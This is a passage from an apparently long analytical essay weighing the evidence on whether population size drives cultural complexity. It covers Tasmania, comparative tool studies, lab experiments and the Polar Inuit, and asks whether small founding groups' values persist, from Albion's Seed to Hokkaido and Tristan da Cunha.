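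This side gets some support from Jones, who had noticed that Tasmania had roughly as many people per square kilometre as much of the mainland did in similar environments, with far fewer kinds of tool. He called this a paradox, though he acknowledged that western Victoria was much more densely populated. If many of the mainland's extra tools did little to feed people, Tasmanians would have lost little by doing without them. Jones suspected as much, and asked why mainlanders needed five or ten slightly different spears when one worked.

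Henrich's main answer is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. It lies about ten degrees farther south than Tasmania and has similar winds and vegetation. Its Ona and Yahgan peoples also moved about in small bands and lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land animals. If a cold coast made fishing and warm clothes a waste of effort, the Ona and Yahgan should have given them up too. Instead, they fished with baited lines, barbed spears and nets. They sewed capes from skins, wore moccasins and leggings, and greased their robes as well as their bodies. The Yahgan paddled sturdy canoes of sewn bark. Making one kind of bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and four types of wood.

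Henrich also objects that each rival explanation covers only one or two items. Vanderwal's explanation doesn't show why Tasmanians kept their warm clothes through the much colder Ice Age, and Allen's doesn't show why people would forget how to fish altogether, even though fish could have fed them in a bad season.

The comparison is good evidence that climate alone did not make these things useless, but much weaker evidence that Tasmanians lost them. The Fuegians had bows, for example, but Henrich's list of mainland Australian tools includes none, so isolation from the mainland can hardly explain why Tasmania had none.

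Comparing the Tasmanians with the Fuegians is also a weak test of the effect of population size. Henrich notes that the Fuegians were at least twice as numerous and kept in touch with larger groups to the north, which he thinks explains their better tools. But the Fuegians had no fishhooks, fish traps or pottery, and he suggests their partial isolation might explain that. If the size of the network can explain both what a people has and what it lacks, one such case is little evidence that size matters.

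Read answered Henrich's 2006 reply in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*. He accepted the mathematics but argued that the model rests on an invalid assumption when applied to hunter-gatherers' tools, and that it still did not fit the Tasmanian evidence.

### The 2016 exchange

In April 2016, Vaesen and colleagues wrote that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. If Henrich is right, the points should have been harder to make than the things Tasmanians kept making. But making one took only a few simple actions, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface.

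Vaesen and colleagues then listed harder things that Tasmanians did after they had stopped making bone points. They wove baskets and built bark canoes and waterproof shelters. They mined ochre, worked it and passed it on to other groups, and they made necklaces from human bone and pierced shells. They held funeral rites and scarred their bodies. They passed on much of their knowledge through songs, dances and stories, many of which survived into the 1830s and would have been harder to learn than rubbing a bone to a point. Vaesen and colleagues concluded that there is no reason to think isolation made Tasmanian culture less complex. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later report of an experiment with paper planes, accepts this reading of the Tasmanian evidence.

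This is a serious problem for Henrich, because his model makes hard skills disappear first. But the objection depends on ranking skills by difficulty, and nobody has measured how hard any of them is to copy. A skill with more steps need not be more difficult in Henrich's sense, which is the ratio α/β. Even a long popular song, for example, may be easy to keep, because everyone hears it many times and can correct a singer who gets it wrong. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by experimenting with the old techniques, which would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

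The bone points may also have disappeared because people lost the harder skill of making warm clothing. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the points to make it, so they would have had less use for the points once they could no longer make the clothing. But they would also have stopped making the points if they no longer wanted warm clothing. This is plausible because the climate after the Ice Age was milder, though Aboriginal people in the slightly warmer south of the mainland still wore possum-skin cloaks.

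The two sides also describe some of the same objects differently. Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanian canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts of limited use that women often had to pull while swimming in cold water. They also measure complexity differently. In his 2006 reply, Henrich took the most complex tool in each of four categories and added up the parts, which gave Tasmania a score of 7 when its climate would predict about 27. But he counted only tools for getting food, so baskets, canoes, necklaces and songs could not raise the score. Tasmanians could have had very simple hunting gear and a rich culture in other respects.

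In November 2016, Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues mostly defended the theory in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a short letter replying to their critics, with a long appendix. They wrote that in the studies the critics had cited on learning from parents, children first learn from a parent but later copy someone more successful. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The critics' simulation of people who learn only from their parents was therefore a special case, for which Henrich's original equation already gave the same result.

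Henrich and colleagues also argued that people can copy both common behaviour and skilled individuals. For example, a young hunter might pick out the three best hunters and then do what most of them do. They also pointed out that several studies their critics relied on had measured complexity with the same counts of tools and parts as Henrich, so the critics' own evidence would be worthless if those counts were.

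The reply did not address the bone points. The appendix left the Tasmanian evidence, which needed a detailed review, for a separate paper and added that "little hinges on this single example". That is a reasonable defence of the general theory, which has other evidence for and against it, but it does not answer the objection about Tasmania. To use the island as proof that small populations lose hard skills, one needs a hard skill that Tasmanians certainly had and certainly lost, and bone points are a poor example.

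### Why did Tasmanians refuse fish?

Fishing might be a better example. Vaesen and colleagues claim that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, but fish bones disappear from the archaeological record just as clearly. If Tasmanians used traps to catch 30 species, they may have lost a demanding skill.

The Tasmanians may never have fished at all, however. Everett Bassett argued that the fish remains at Rocky Cape match, in size and kind, what people would find in the guts of seals they butchered. Henrich objects that the seal bones continue until Europeans arrived, while the fish bones stop. That is a good objection unless people began to gut their seals somewhere else. Henrich adds that his argument doesn't depend on the Tasmanians having lost fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if a coastal people had never developed it. But never developing a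 skill is different from losing one. If fishing is not counted as a loss, bone tools are the only loss that archaeologists can see directly.

Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were surprised at the size of the Europeans' catches and disgusted at the thought of eating them. Tasmanians repeatedly turned down fish but readily accepted other gifts. This is odd if they had only forgotten how to fish, since people who had lost the skill should still enjoy fish that others had caught.

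Henrich argues that the disgust came after people stopped fishing. Their children grew up without seeing anyone eat fish, and he thinks people who haven't learned otherwise tend to be disgusted by cold, slimy, smelly food. He felt the same disgust at the insect larvae that his hosts in the Peruvian Amazon ate as snacks. He also notes that Tasmanians happily ate the Europeans' bread but refused the butter.

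The avoidance may instead have come first. A change in belief may have made fish forbidden or unclean, so people stopped catching it and lost a skill they no longer needed. Neither the butter nor the disgust rules this out, since people can have a taboo against one food and simply dislike another, and taboos often produce disgust. Many people raised with a religious ban on pork find its smell revolting. A third possibility, close to Allen's, is that people found easier food and the disgust followed. All three would leave the same remains, with fish bones in the older layers and none in the later ones.

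One problem with the lost-skill version is that easy skills survive in Henrich's model, and some ways of catching fish are easy. Tasmanians had spears, and Tasmanian women were expert divers who brought up shellfish and crustaceans from cold water. A low stone wall that strands fish when the tide goes out doesn't seem especially hard to copy. Henrich objects that his opponents must explain why people gave up every kind of fish, in every season and by every method, but his own explanation has the same difficulty. A taboo would easily account for it. But the early accounts, as Henrich summarises them, describe surprise, disgust and refusal, with no stated rule or penalty for breaking one, so the evidence for a taboo is also weak.

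The order of events matters when treating Tasmania as a warning about values. If a taboo came first, Tasmanians gained a norm that spread over the whole island and lasted nearly 4,000 years in a population of a few thousand. That would not be a case of losing a demanding value because too few people could teach it. Avoiding fish when everyone else does takes no special skill, so Henrich's model would not explain the change, though conformity could help explain why it lasted. If Henrich is right that the fishing skill was lost first, people's tastes changed because of the loss, and their descendants did not want back what had been lost, even when sailors offered them free fish.

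## Does population size predict cultural complexity elsewhere?

Tasmania is a single case, and several explanations fit it, so comparing many societies is a better test of whether larger populations have more elaborate cultures. Most such comparisons follow the method of the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, who counted the tools people use directly to get food and the distinct parts of each one. A spear with a wooden shaft, a stone point and a binding, for example, counts as one tool with three parts.

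Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, give tool counts for five Aboriginal peoples. The Tasmanians had 11 tools with 15 parts in all, and the Tiwi, who live on islands off northern Australia, had 11 tools with 14 parts. The Pitapita of Queensland had 15 tools with 63 parts. None of the five had close to the hundreds of extra tools in Henrich's comparison, a figure based on Jones's rough total for several mainland peoples combined. But these counts, like Henrich's score for Tasmania, cover only tools for getting food.

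### Eight comparative tests

The risk hypothesis competes with population size as an explanation for complex tools. The archaeologist Robin Torrence argued that people make more specialised tools, which tend to have more parts, where the food supply is more likely to fail. An Arctic hunter who loses a wounded seal may have nothing else to eat, so a harpoon with a line and floats is worth making. Researchers usually estimate risk from temperature, rainfall or plant growth.

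Vaesen and colleagues therefore counted a test of population size as adequate only if it also considered at least one other possible cause. Eight studies had met that standard by 2016. Two found a link with population size and six did not.

| People studied | What the researchers counted | What best predicted or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 farming and fishing groups in Oceania | Tools for marine foraging, and parts per tool | Population size |
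| 40 farming and herding groups worldwide | Food-getting tools and their parts | Population size |
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups worldwide | Food-getting tools and their parts | Risk |
| The same 20 groups, reanalysed | The same, with extra measures | Risk, then how often people moved |
| 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America | All kinds of objects and techniques | Risk |
| 49 hunter-gatherer groups on several continents | Food-getting tools and their parts | Risk |
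| Fishers in central California, 950 to 700 years ago | A switch from nets to hooks | Changed returns from fishing |
| Hunter-gatherers in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Types of stone point | Global temperature |

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd carried out the Oceanian study, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool. Malekula, in Vanuatu, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71. The link held when Kline and Boyd allowed for risk and for how closely ethnographers had studied each group. But the sample was small, at ten groups, and the effect of population size was modest. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool.

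The other positive result comes from *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013). Population size alone accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. Adding rainfall and temperature raised each figure by less than three percentage points.

The six negative results are not all independent, because Read reused the 20 groups from an earlier study. The Californian case is also less clearly negative than it looks. Fishers there gave up nets for hooks and lines, which catch less food per hour, while the population was falling. Codding and Jones, who studied the change, reasoned that people who were losing a skill would drift slowly back to an older technique, but the Californians switched quickly, and to a new kind of hook. Codding and Jones concluded that net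 fishing, which needs a team, was no longer as worthwhile as fishing alone. The falling population could still have contributed by making teams harder to assemble, but the problem would then have been a shortage of workers rather than of gifted learners.

### Why would farmers differ from foragers?

Both positive results come from people who grew crops or kept animals, and all six negative ones come from hunter-gatherers. A 2011 study found the same contrast, with a link between population size and cultural complexity among 45 food-producing societies but none among 34 hunter-gatherer societies.

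In their 2013 paper, Collard and colleagues suggest three reasons. Risk may matter more to people who live on wild food. Hunter-gatherers may share knowledge more freely, which would make up for their small numbers. Or population size may matter only above some threshold, perhaps near 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group they had studied. A threshold fits Henrich's formula badly, because in the formula growth from 100 to 1,000 learners helps as much as growth from 10,000 to 100,000.

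Vaesen and colleagues offer a fourth reason, which would undermine the positive results. Larger societies tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who practise a few hard tasks. Specialists can make a society's tools more complex even though fewer people learn each craft, the reverse of Henrich's mechanism. Neither positive study accounted for specialization.

### Who belongs to the population?

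Supporters of the theory reply that the hunter-gatherer studies measured the wrong population. Henrich's model concerns everyone who can learn from one another, but ethnographers usually estimate the size of a named group. If a group of 500 trades and intermarries with neighbours who number 5,000, its members may be able to learn from 5,500 people. Kline and Boyd chose islands partly for this reason. They argued that earlier studies of continental peoples had no figures for contact between groups and so did not test the theory.

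People who live in small bands can still have contact with many others. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, cite a study of two hunter-gatherer peoples in which a typical adult interacts with more than 300 adults of the same sex over a lifetime. A male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males. The size of the group that shares knowledge also depends on the skill. Members of one hunter-gatherer people shared knowledge of medicinal plants mostly with spouses and relatives, but shared other uses of plants much more widely.

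In their 2016 review, Collard and colleagues give two answers to the complaint about population estimates. First, most of the estimates for hunter-gatherers came from the same kinds of source as those for farmers, where the link did appear. Second, hunter-gatherers have more complex tools in less productive environments, so better estimates would support the theory only if those environments turned out to hold more people, and researchers find that they hold fewer.

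Neither answer settles the matter. Farming populations vary far more in size than foraging ones, so an error that hides the effect among foragers might barely obscure it among farmers. The second answer is about how many people live in a place, while the theory is about how many people they learn from. People in harsh country may keep ties with people far away because they need somewhere to go in a bad year. But until someone measures those ties, the objection explains why the theory might have failed the tests but doesn't support it.

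Estimates for the distant past are weaker still. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density Europe had when art and advanced hunting tools appeared there. The dates roughly matched the appearance of similar objects in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in much of Asia. Later estimates from whole genomes imply that these objects first appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and reached Europe when its population was unusually low. Archaeologists have also estimated population size from shellfish remains in ancient rubbish heaps, because larger populations eat more shellfish and leave fewer large ones. In South Africa the shells did not get smaller when complex behaviour first appeared.

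Even an accurate count for one date could mislead. In *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016) simulated one population growing from 30 people to 530 and another shrinking from 530. The two could have different numbers of cultural traits when they were the same size, because gains and losses take time. At a given date, a growing population might therefore have fewer tools than a smaller, declining one.

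### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Researchers can set a group's size in a laboratory and watch who copies whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and each could see how well the others had done and copy one of them. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead, the simpler task, and kept the net from getting worse. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse.

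Larger groups have also done better on other tasks, so the case for group size doesn't depend on that dispute. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) set up chains in which each generation, of either one person or five, passed on instructions or a video to the next. Over time the chains of five became better at drawing a symbol with complicated graphics software, and they were more likely to retain the ability to tie a difficult knot. Although learners in these chains could study all five predecessors, most copied the best one, as Henrich's model assumes.

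Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found that larger groups can also help by letting people combine what several others have worked out, without needing an exceptional individual. Eighty students each had 12 minutes to start a 100-piece jigsaw from scratch, without a picture of the finished puzzle. In five chains, each generation was one student, who could see the previous student's unfinished puzzle. In another five, each generation was three students, who worked separately and could see all three puzzles from the previous generation. By the fourth generation, students in the groups of three were connecting more pieces than the first generation had, while those in the single-student chains did not improve.

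Combining features from several designs is harder when the features must suit each other. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had students build paper planes after watching one, two or three predecessors, and found no advantage in watching more of them. A plane with the wings of one good design and the nose of another may fly badly.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay, Caldwell and two colleagues report a much larger version with 543 students. Students who saw one earlier plane built planes that flew about 1.2 metres farther by the eighth generation. Those who saw two or four showed no reliable improvement, even though the larger groups had started with more varied designs and a better best plane. They also copied less exactly. Fay and colleagues suggest that the folds and flight distances of several planes were too much to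 remember at once.

Derex and Mesoudi object that the students had to watch every predecessor for the same length of time, while learners in Henrich's model learn only from the best. That is a fair defence of the model. But people outside a laboratory can't always tell who is best or avoid learning from everyone else, and when they can't, a larger group may not help.

Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, from four research groups, that support an effect of group size. The largest groups had 16 members, and the tasks took minutes or hours. Henrich's formula implies that going from 800 learners to 4,000 helps as much as going from 1 to 5, but the groups in these experiments were too small to test this.

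### Can groups be too well connected?

If everyone copies the same successful person, useful discoveries are less likely to disappear, but people become more alike and have fewer ideas to combine. Derex and Boyd tested this in 2016 with 144 students in groups of six. As Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains, the students mixed six ingredients on a computer to find a cure for a virus, and the best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while in others each student could see only some members' results. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58% of students in the partly connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with none in the fully connected groups.

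The task favoured this outcome, because a group that settled on one promising path would never make the second discovery. Faster sharing should help when a problem has only one path to the solution. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) modelled the trade-off in *Divide and conquer* and found that culture accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of separation. Groups lose what they know when they have too little contact and stop producing different things when they have too much.

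Derex and Mesoudi caution that these results may not apply to difficult skills, because participants in the experiments could see exactly how well each solution worked and copy it at once. A visitor who stays for a day may not be able to teach anyone to build a canoe. Dense networks may therefore be better for skills that are hard to learn, and sparse ones for ideas that are easy to learn and judge.

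Models in which tools can be combined can also imply very large effects of population size. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models a population of N people that invents tools at a rate proportional to N and is less likely to lose each tool as N rises. The number of ordinary tools then settles at a level proportional to N². The number of tools made by combining earlier ones is proportional to N⁴, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. Merging two separate populations of equal size would therefore double their total number of ordinary tools and multiply the number of combined tools by eight. Actual toolkits grow far more slowly with population. If the N² rule held in Oceania, Hawaii would have had 62,500 times as many tools as Malekula.

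Chimpanzees provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2024 Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared chimpanzee populations across Africa, using genetic similarities to trace past migration. Females usually leave their birth group when they mature and can take local techniques with them. Populations with stronger migration links were more likely to share complex techniques that use several tools in sequence, such as opening a termite nest with one stick and fishing for the insects with another. Simple techniques showed no such pattern, perhaps because chimpanzees can easily reinvent them. This is only a correlation, so similar habitats could explain part of it.

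### The Polar Inuit

The clearest human example of contact restoring lost skills comes from north-west Greenland. The Polar Inuit numbered a couple of hundred and were cut off from other Inuit. According to their oral history, which the explorer Knud Rasmussen recorded in the early 1900s, an epidemic around the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew the most. The survivors went for decades without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, which are pronged fishing spears. In the 1860s, Inuit from the Baffin Island region reached them and taught them to make all three again.

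This case avoids the main difficulty with Tasmania. Researchers don't have to infer from old rubbish heaps whether the Polar Inuit once had kayaks and bows, and the quick return to both suggests that people had not given them up as useless. More sea ice could have made kayaks less valuable for a time, but it would not explain why people needed visitors to show them how to make bows.

The Greenland case is weaker evidence for the gradual decline in Henrich's model, because the teachers seem to have died within a short time. Suppose only five people in a community can build a kayak, and because they are old, each has an 80% chance of dying in an epidemic. All five die about a third of the time. If 500 people in a larger population had the skill and faced the same risk, some would almost certainly survive. In both accounts a small population is more likely to lose a skill, but in Greenland the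 risk came from chance, as it does in drift and founder effects.

### Size, contact and environment together

Fogarty and colleagues suggest how the conflicting surveys might fit together. In their model, harsh and unpredictable environments may lead people to invent more, so differences in risk matter most where conditions are severe. The effect of population size is easier to see where the environment is mild and stable. The ten Oceanian groups lived in broadly similar environments, which may be why population size mattered there.

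Derex and Mesoudi similarly distinguish between the tools people need, which depend on risk, and the tools they can maintain, which population size limits. On this view, a people with a simple toolkit may have no use for a more complex one, so a survey that finds no effect of population size does not refute the theory. But if most hunter-gatherers stay well below the limit set by population size, as Andersson and Read believe, that limit seldom explains anything about their tools.

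A recent study gives some support to both sides. In *Reexploring drivers of technological variation through the complex landscapes of cultural evolution*, Clark, Timbrell and colleagues (2026) re-examined Oswalt's hunter-gatherer data with newer measures of diet, climate and population. They concluded that the distribution of food resources influences tools most directly, but that population and climate constrain what is possible. The population measure that mattered most was the size of seasonal gatherings. People plausibly learn from one another at these gatherings, so their size may be a better estimate of the pool of learners than the total population.

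Environment therefore has the most consistent support as an explanation of hunter-gatherers' tools, though it did not predict the tools of the 40 farming and herding groups. Clark and colleagues have found a role for population, so it is now too strong to claim, as Read and Andersson do, that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour risk and count against Henrich's model. The effect of population size has good support in experiments with small groups and moderate support among farmers, where specialisation remains a possible alternative explanation. Experiments and evidence from Greenland support the benefits of contact, but the idea that partial separation is best rests mostly on models and on tasks that reward it.

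Nearly all this evidence concerns tools, which people can judge by how well they work. Derex and Mesoudi describe one study of folk tales that counted types of tale, recurring events and narrative details, and found no sign that larger populations had more complex tales. They argue that the theory doesn't predict such a pattern, because a story with more parts doesn't necessarily convey its meaning any better. Small groups might even elaborate their stories and customs more, to distinguish themselves from their neighbours.

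## Do the values of small founding groups last?

Songs, tools and folk tales are only indirect evidence about values. A more direct test is whether communities still hold their founders' values. Several scholars have argued that they do, even where later arrivals far outnumber the founders' descendants.

### Theories of first settlement

In 1973 the geographer Wilbur Zelinsky proposed the doctrine of first effective settlement, which holds that the first group to establish a lasting society in a territory has a crucial influence on its later culture, however small the group is. A few dozen early colonists could therefore matter more than tens of thousands of immigrants a few generations later. One plausible reason is that newcomers find a language, laws and churches already in place, and fitting in is easier for each of them than changing everyone else.

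Zelinsky thought settlers only partly reproduce the society they left. According to *The Anglosphere in America*, a set of notes on his book, he thought emigrants differed from the people who stayed behind, and that a long-distance move changes a culture "however zealously the immigrants may try to prevent such changes". He also allowed for the effects of later local developments and continuing contact with the rest of the world.

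The word "effective" makes the doctrine hard to test. The Dutch founded New York, but its people ended up speaking English and living under English law. A defender can always say that a first settlement with little lasting influence was not effective. Geographers also criticised the tradition Zelinsky worked in for treating culture as something above individuals, with laws of its own. That view does not explain how an immigrant's child comes to share a founder's values.

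The political scientist Louis Hartz proposed a mechanism by which founders' values could last in *The Founding of New Societies* (1964). In Europe, he argued, liberalism grew out of a struggle with feudal conservatism, and socialism out of the struggle between those two. A colony begins with only a fragment of the parent society. English settlers took liberalism to America, French settlers took feudal attitudes to Quebec, and working-class radicals took their politics to Australia. Each fragment had left its opponents behind, so its politics stopped developing. Americans had no aristocracy to overthrow and never developed a strong socialist movement.

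The sampling formulas imply only that a value nobody brought will be missing at the start. Hartz thought its absence could also prevent other values from developing later, because political ideas grow out of argument.

Kloppenberg's *In Retrospect* (2001) describes Hartz's earlier book on American liberalism as still influential after almost half a century. But historians have found much in early America that was not liberal, including an ideal of civic duty taken from ancient republics and a long tradition of racial hierarchy. Canadian scholars disagree about whether loyalists who fled the American Revolution gave English Canada a conservative streak or brought much the same liberalism. In Australia the theory "did not win assent or committed followers", according to the historian John Hirst (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Louis Hartz*).

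### Four British cultures in America

In *Albion's Seed* (1989), the historian David Hackett Fischer made the most detailed case for founders' influence. He argued that four groups of migrants brought four regional British cultures to America. The table takes its dates from *The Multicultural Origins of British America* (Mancall, 1992) and its summary of the settlers' values from *Sticky Traditions* (Giuliano, 2026), a review of research on cultural norms.

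| Settlers | Main period | Destination | Values, according to Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puritans from eastern England | 1629–1640 | Massachusetts | Order and universal education |
| A small Royalist elite and many servants from southern England | 1642–1675 | Virginia | Inequality as natural, low taxes, little schooling |
| Quakers and others from the North Midlands and Wales | 1675–1725 | Delaware Valley | Personal freedom and equal rights |
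| People from northern Britain and northern Ireland | 1718–1775 | Appalachian backcountry | Freedom from constraint, minimal government |

Fischer compared the groups on 24 subjects, from building and food to death and power. For example, he found that Puritan discipline kept the share of pregnant brides lower than elsewhere. Virginians punished the parents of illegitimate children mainly because the parish had to support the child and a master lost a servant's work. Fewer than a fifth of Americans now descend from British settlers, but Fischer thought the four cultures still shaped how Americans speak, vote and think about freedom.

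Several of the critics Mancall quotes dispute the link between the British regions and the colonies. Peter Clark thought that Fischer chose his evidence selectively and that the regions "lack coherence and plausibility". Jack Greene accused him of paying too little attention to when and where his evidence came from. This is a serious criticism of a theory of persistence, because evidence from long after the founding may reflect what settlers learned in America. James Horn called parts of the account of Virginia "fiction". Virginia Anderson objected that "cultures are not seeds" and that Fischer gave the settlers no desires of their own.

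Alan Taylor complained that Fischer reduced each culture to the outlook of its ruling elite. If he is right, the book is better evidence that powerful people shape a culture than that early arrivals do. Most early migrants to Virginia were servants, who arrived as early as their masters but had little say over the colony's laws.

Another Puritan colony counts against any simple theory of founders. Puritans settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, at about the same time as Massachusetts. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, cite it as a case of rapid change, because its people abandoned their traditional values and took up large-scale slavery and privateering. The two colonies' founders had similar beliefs, but Providence Island had a climate suited to plantations and was close to Spanish treasure fleets.

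### The American frontier and Hokkaido

Economists and psychologists have compared many places or people to avoid relying on selected examples. In *Frontier Culture* (2020), Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse tested the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's 1893 claim that the frontier had made Americans individualistic. They calculated how long each US county had been on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. Counties with longer frontier experience are still more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution. The pattern holds in the North and the South, and in cities and the countryside. Many historians reacted with hostility, according to the blog post *On the Frontier Thesis*, which itself calls Turner's thesis outdated.

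The study is good evidence that early conditions can have long-lasting effects, but the founders' values are only part of the explanation. Giuliano notes that the frontier attracted people who were already individualistic and then made them more so, because harsh conditions and abundant land rewarded self-reliance.

Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, is a useful comparison because its settlers came from a much less individualistic culture. The indigenous Ainu lived there by hunting and gathering. From the second half of the 1800s, the government sent jobless samurai to settle the island, and many farmers followed. In 2006 Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues asked students about a recent emotional experience. Happiness was linked mainly to feelings such as pride among Americans and to feelings such as closeness to others among mainland Japanese. Students born in Hokkaido were more like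 the Americans. The University of Michigan's *‘Cowboy’ culture can be seen in some Japanese* described their attitudes to independence as "very different" from those of other Japanese.

*Voluntary settlement and its consequences on predictors of happiness* (Ishii, Kitayama and Uchida, 2014) found a more mixed pattern. In its first experiment, 80 students born in Hokkaido, 68 mainlanders studying there, 475 mainlanders at Kyoto University and 59 American students answered questions about ten situations. When Hokkaido-born students had a good time with friends, their happiness was linked much more strongly to feeling close to others than to feeling proud (standardized coefficients of 0.68 and 0.29). In six situations that did not centre on other people, such as reading a book or sitting in traffic, neither feeling predicted happiness reliably better than the other. Ishii and colleagues concluded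 that Hokkaido has a hybrid culture. The uneven sample sizes weaken that conclusion, because a sample of 475 can reveal differences that a sample of 80 would miss.

The results from mainlanders in Hokkaido are harder for any theory of founders to explain. In both studies they resembled those of students born on the island, even though the mainlanders had not grown up among the settlers' descendants. Those in the later experiment had lived there for only about five months on average. Kitayama and colleagues suggested that unusually independent mainlanders choose to move to Hokkaido. If so, a place can keep a distinctive outlook by continuing to attract similar people, even if parents do little to pass it down.

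### When do people keep traditions?

Giuliano and Nunn used a simple model to study when people keep their traditions. Each person chooses between two actions. The action that suits the current environment brings a gain of β, and the other brings an equal loss. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. Everyone else finds out which action is right, which reduces their gain by κ. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which the two actions are equally likely to be right.

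Copying costs nothing, but it can fail if a shock has occurred since anyone in the chain of copying last checked. As traditionalists become more common, these chains get longer and copying pays less. The two types do equally well when the share of traditionalists is

(κ/β − Δ) / [(1 − Δ) × κ/β]

Suppose that finding out which action is right uses up half the benefit of taking it. If shocks come in one generation out of ten, 89% of people follow tradition, but only 33% do if shocks come in four out of ten. By this reasoning, a founding group's values should last longest where later generations live much as the founders did.

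To test the prediction, Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much the climate varied across seventy 20-year generations, from 500 to 1900. They reported that people whose ancestors lived with less stable climates attach less importance to tradition. Countries with less stable ancestral climates had changed more in women's work, polygamy and cousin marriage. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those whose ancestors lived with less stable climates were less likely to marry within their group or speak its language at home. Indigenous North Americans from areas with less stable climates were also less likely to speak their traditional language.

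These results are now disputed. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate them and found major discrepancies between the article's description of its individual-level tests and the computer code. When they corrected the code to match the text, they found that the effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied that their sample choices were the most natural ones and that their conclusions did not depend on them. They have since corrected some of the errors, but Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) say that several others remain, and now describe the relationship as "more nuanced". The replication does not cover the comparisons between countries, but the evidence for the model is weaker than it first appeared.

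### Which values change quickly?

Giuliano's review covers research on how fast different values change among immigrants' descendants in the United States. In a 2019 study by Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues, beliefs about whether people are trustworthy, helpful and fair moved fastest towards the American norm. Views on politics, the role of government, sexual morality and abortion moved most slowly, and religious attitudes were the next slowest. Attitudes to the family and women's roles changed at intermediate speeds, with views on women at work changing faster than views on women in politics.

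The ranking varies between settings. Giuliano counts attitudes to redistribution among those that adapt more quickly, and the gap in these attitudes between former East and West Germans has narrowed since reunification. Trust can also change slowly. Another study she describes found that the great-grandchildren of immigrants still partly share the trust levels of the countries their ancestors left.

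If immigrants' descendants keep their own views on government and sex for generations, a large later migration should dilute the founders' influence most on those subjects, so slow change does not necessarily favour the first settlers. There is some evidence of this dilution. Giuliano and Marco Tabellini found that counties with more European immigrants between 1900 and 1930 are more left-leaning today and more supportive of redistribution. The effect was stronger where immigrants had married and lived among the existing population, who seem to have adopted some of the immigrants' views. White Southerners who moved to other parts of the country in the 20th century also spread conservative and racist beliefs, partly because many of them joined the local elite.

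Values can also last without being good or useful. German towns that massacred Jews during the Black Death in the 14th century were more anti-Semitic in the early 20th century than other German towns. The link was much weaker in towns of the Hanseatic League, which depended on trade with outsiders.

### Tristan da Cunha

In very small communities, one can trace the founders' values almost person by person. Britain stationed a garrison on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, in 1816 and withdrew it the next year. Corporal William Glass and his wife and children stayed, as did two stonemasons, Samuel Burnell and John Nankivell. The three men signed an agreement to own their stores and livestock equally and to share all profits and expenses. They also agreed that "no member shall assume any superiority whatever".

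Joint ownership did not last. Burnell and Nankivell left, sailors and shipwreck survivors joined the settlement, several women came from St Helena in 1827, and households came to own their animals separately. The objection to rank lasted much longer. The sociologist Peter Munch, who visited in 1937 and 1938, described people who readily helped one another but would not give or take orders. The islanders still hold their land in common and limit how many animals each family can keep, which stops any family from becoming much richer than the rest.

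The community survived two severe population losses. Emigration had cut it to about 28 people by 1857, and in 1885 fifteen men drowned when they took a lifeboat out to meet a passing ship. Random losses like these can easily remove convictions that only a minority holds, but not a value that everyone shares.

It is less clear that the agreement of 1817 caused the equality. Two of its three signatories soon left, and the later settlers had reasons of their own to dislike officers. The island also had little wealth to fight over, and launching a boat or building a house took many people. Similar people in the same conditions might have become just as equal without any agreement.

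An outside fishing company later brought wages, and a British administrator brought formal government. After a volcanic eruption in 1961, the whole population went to England, where they could compare the two ways of life. They voted 148 to 5 to go home, and most returned in 1963.

### Pitcairn

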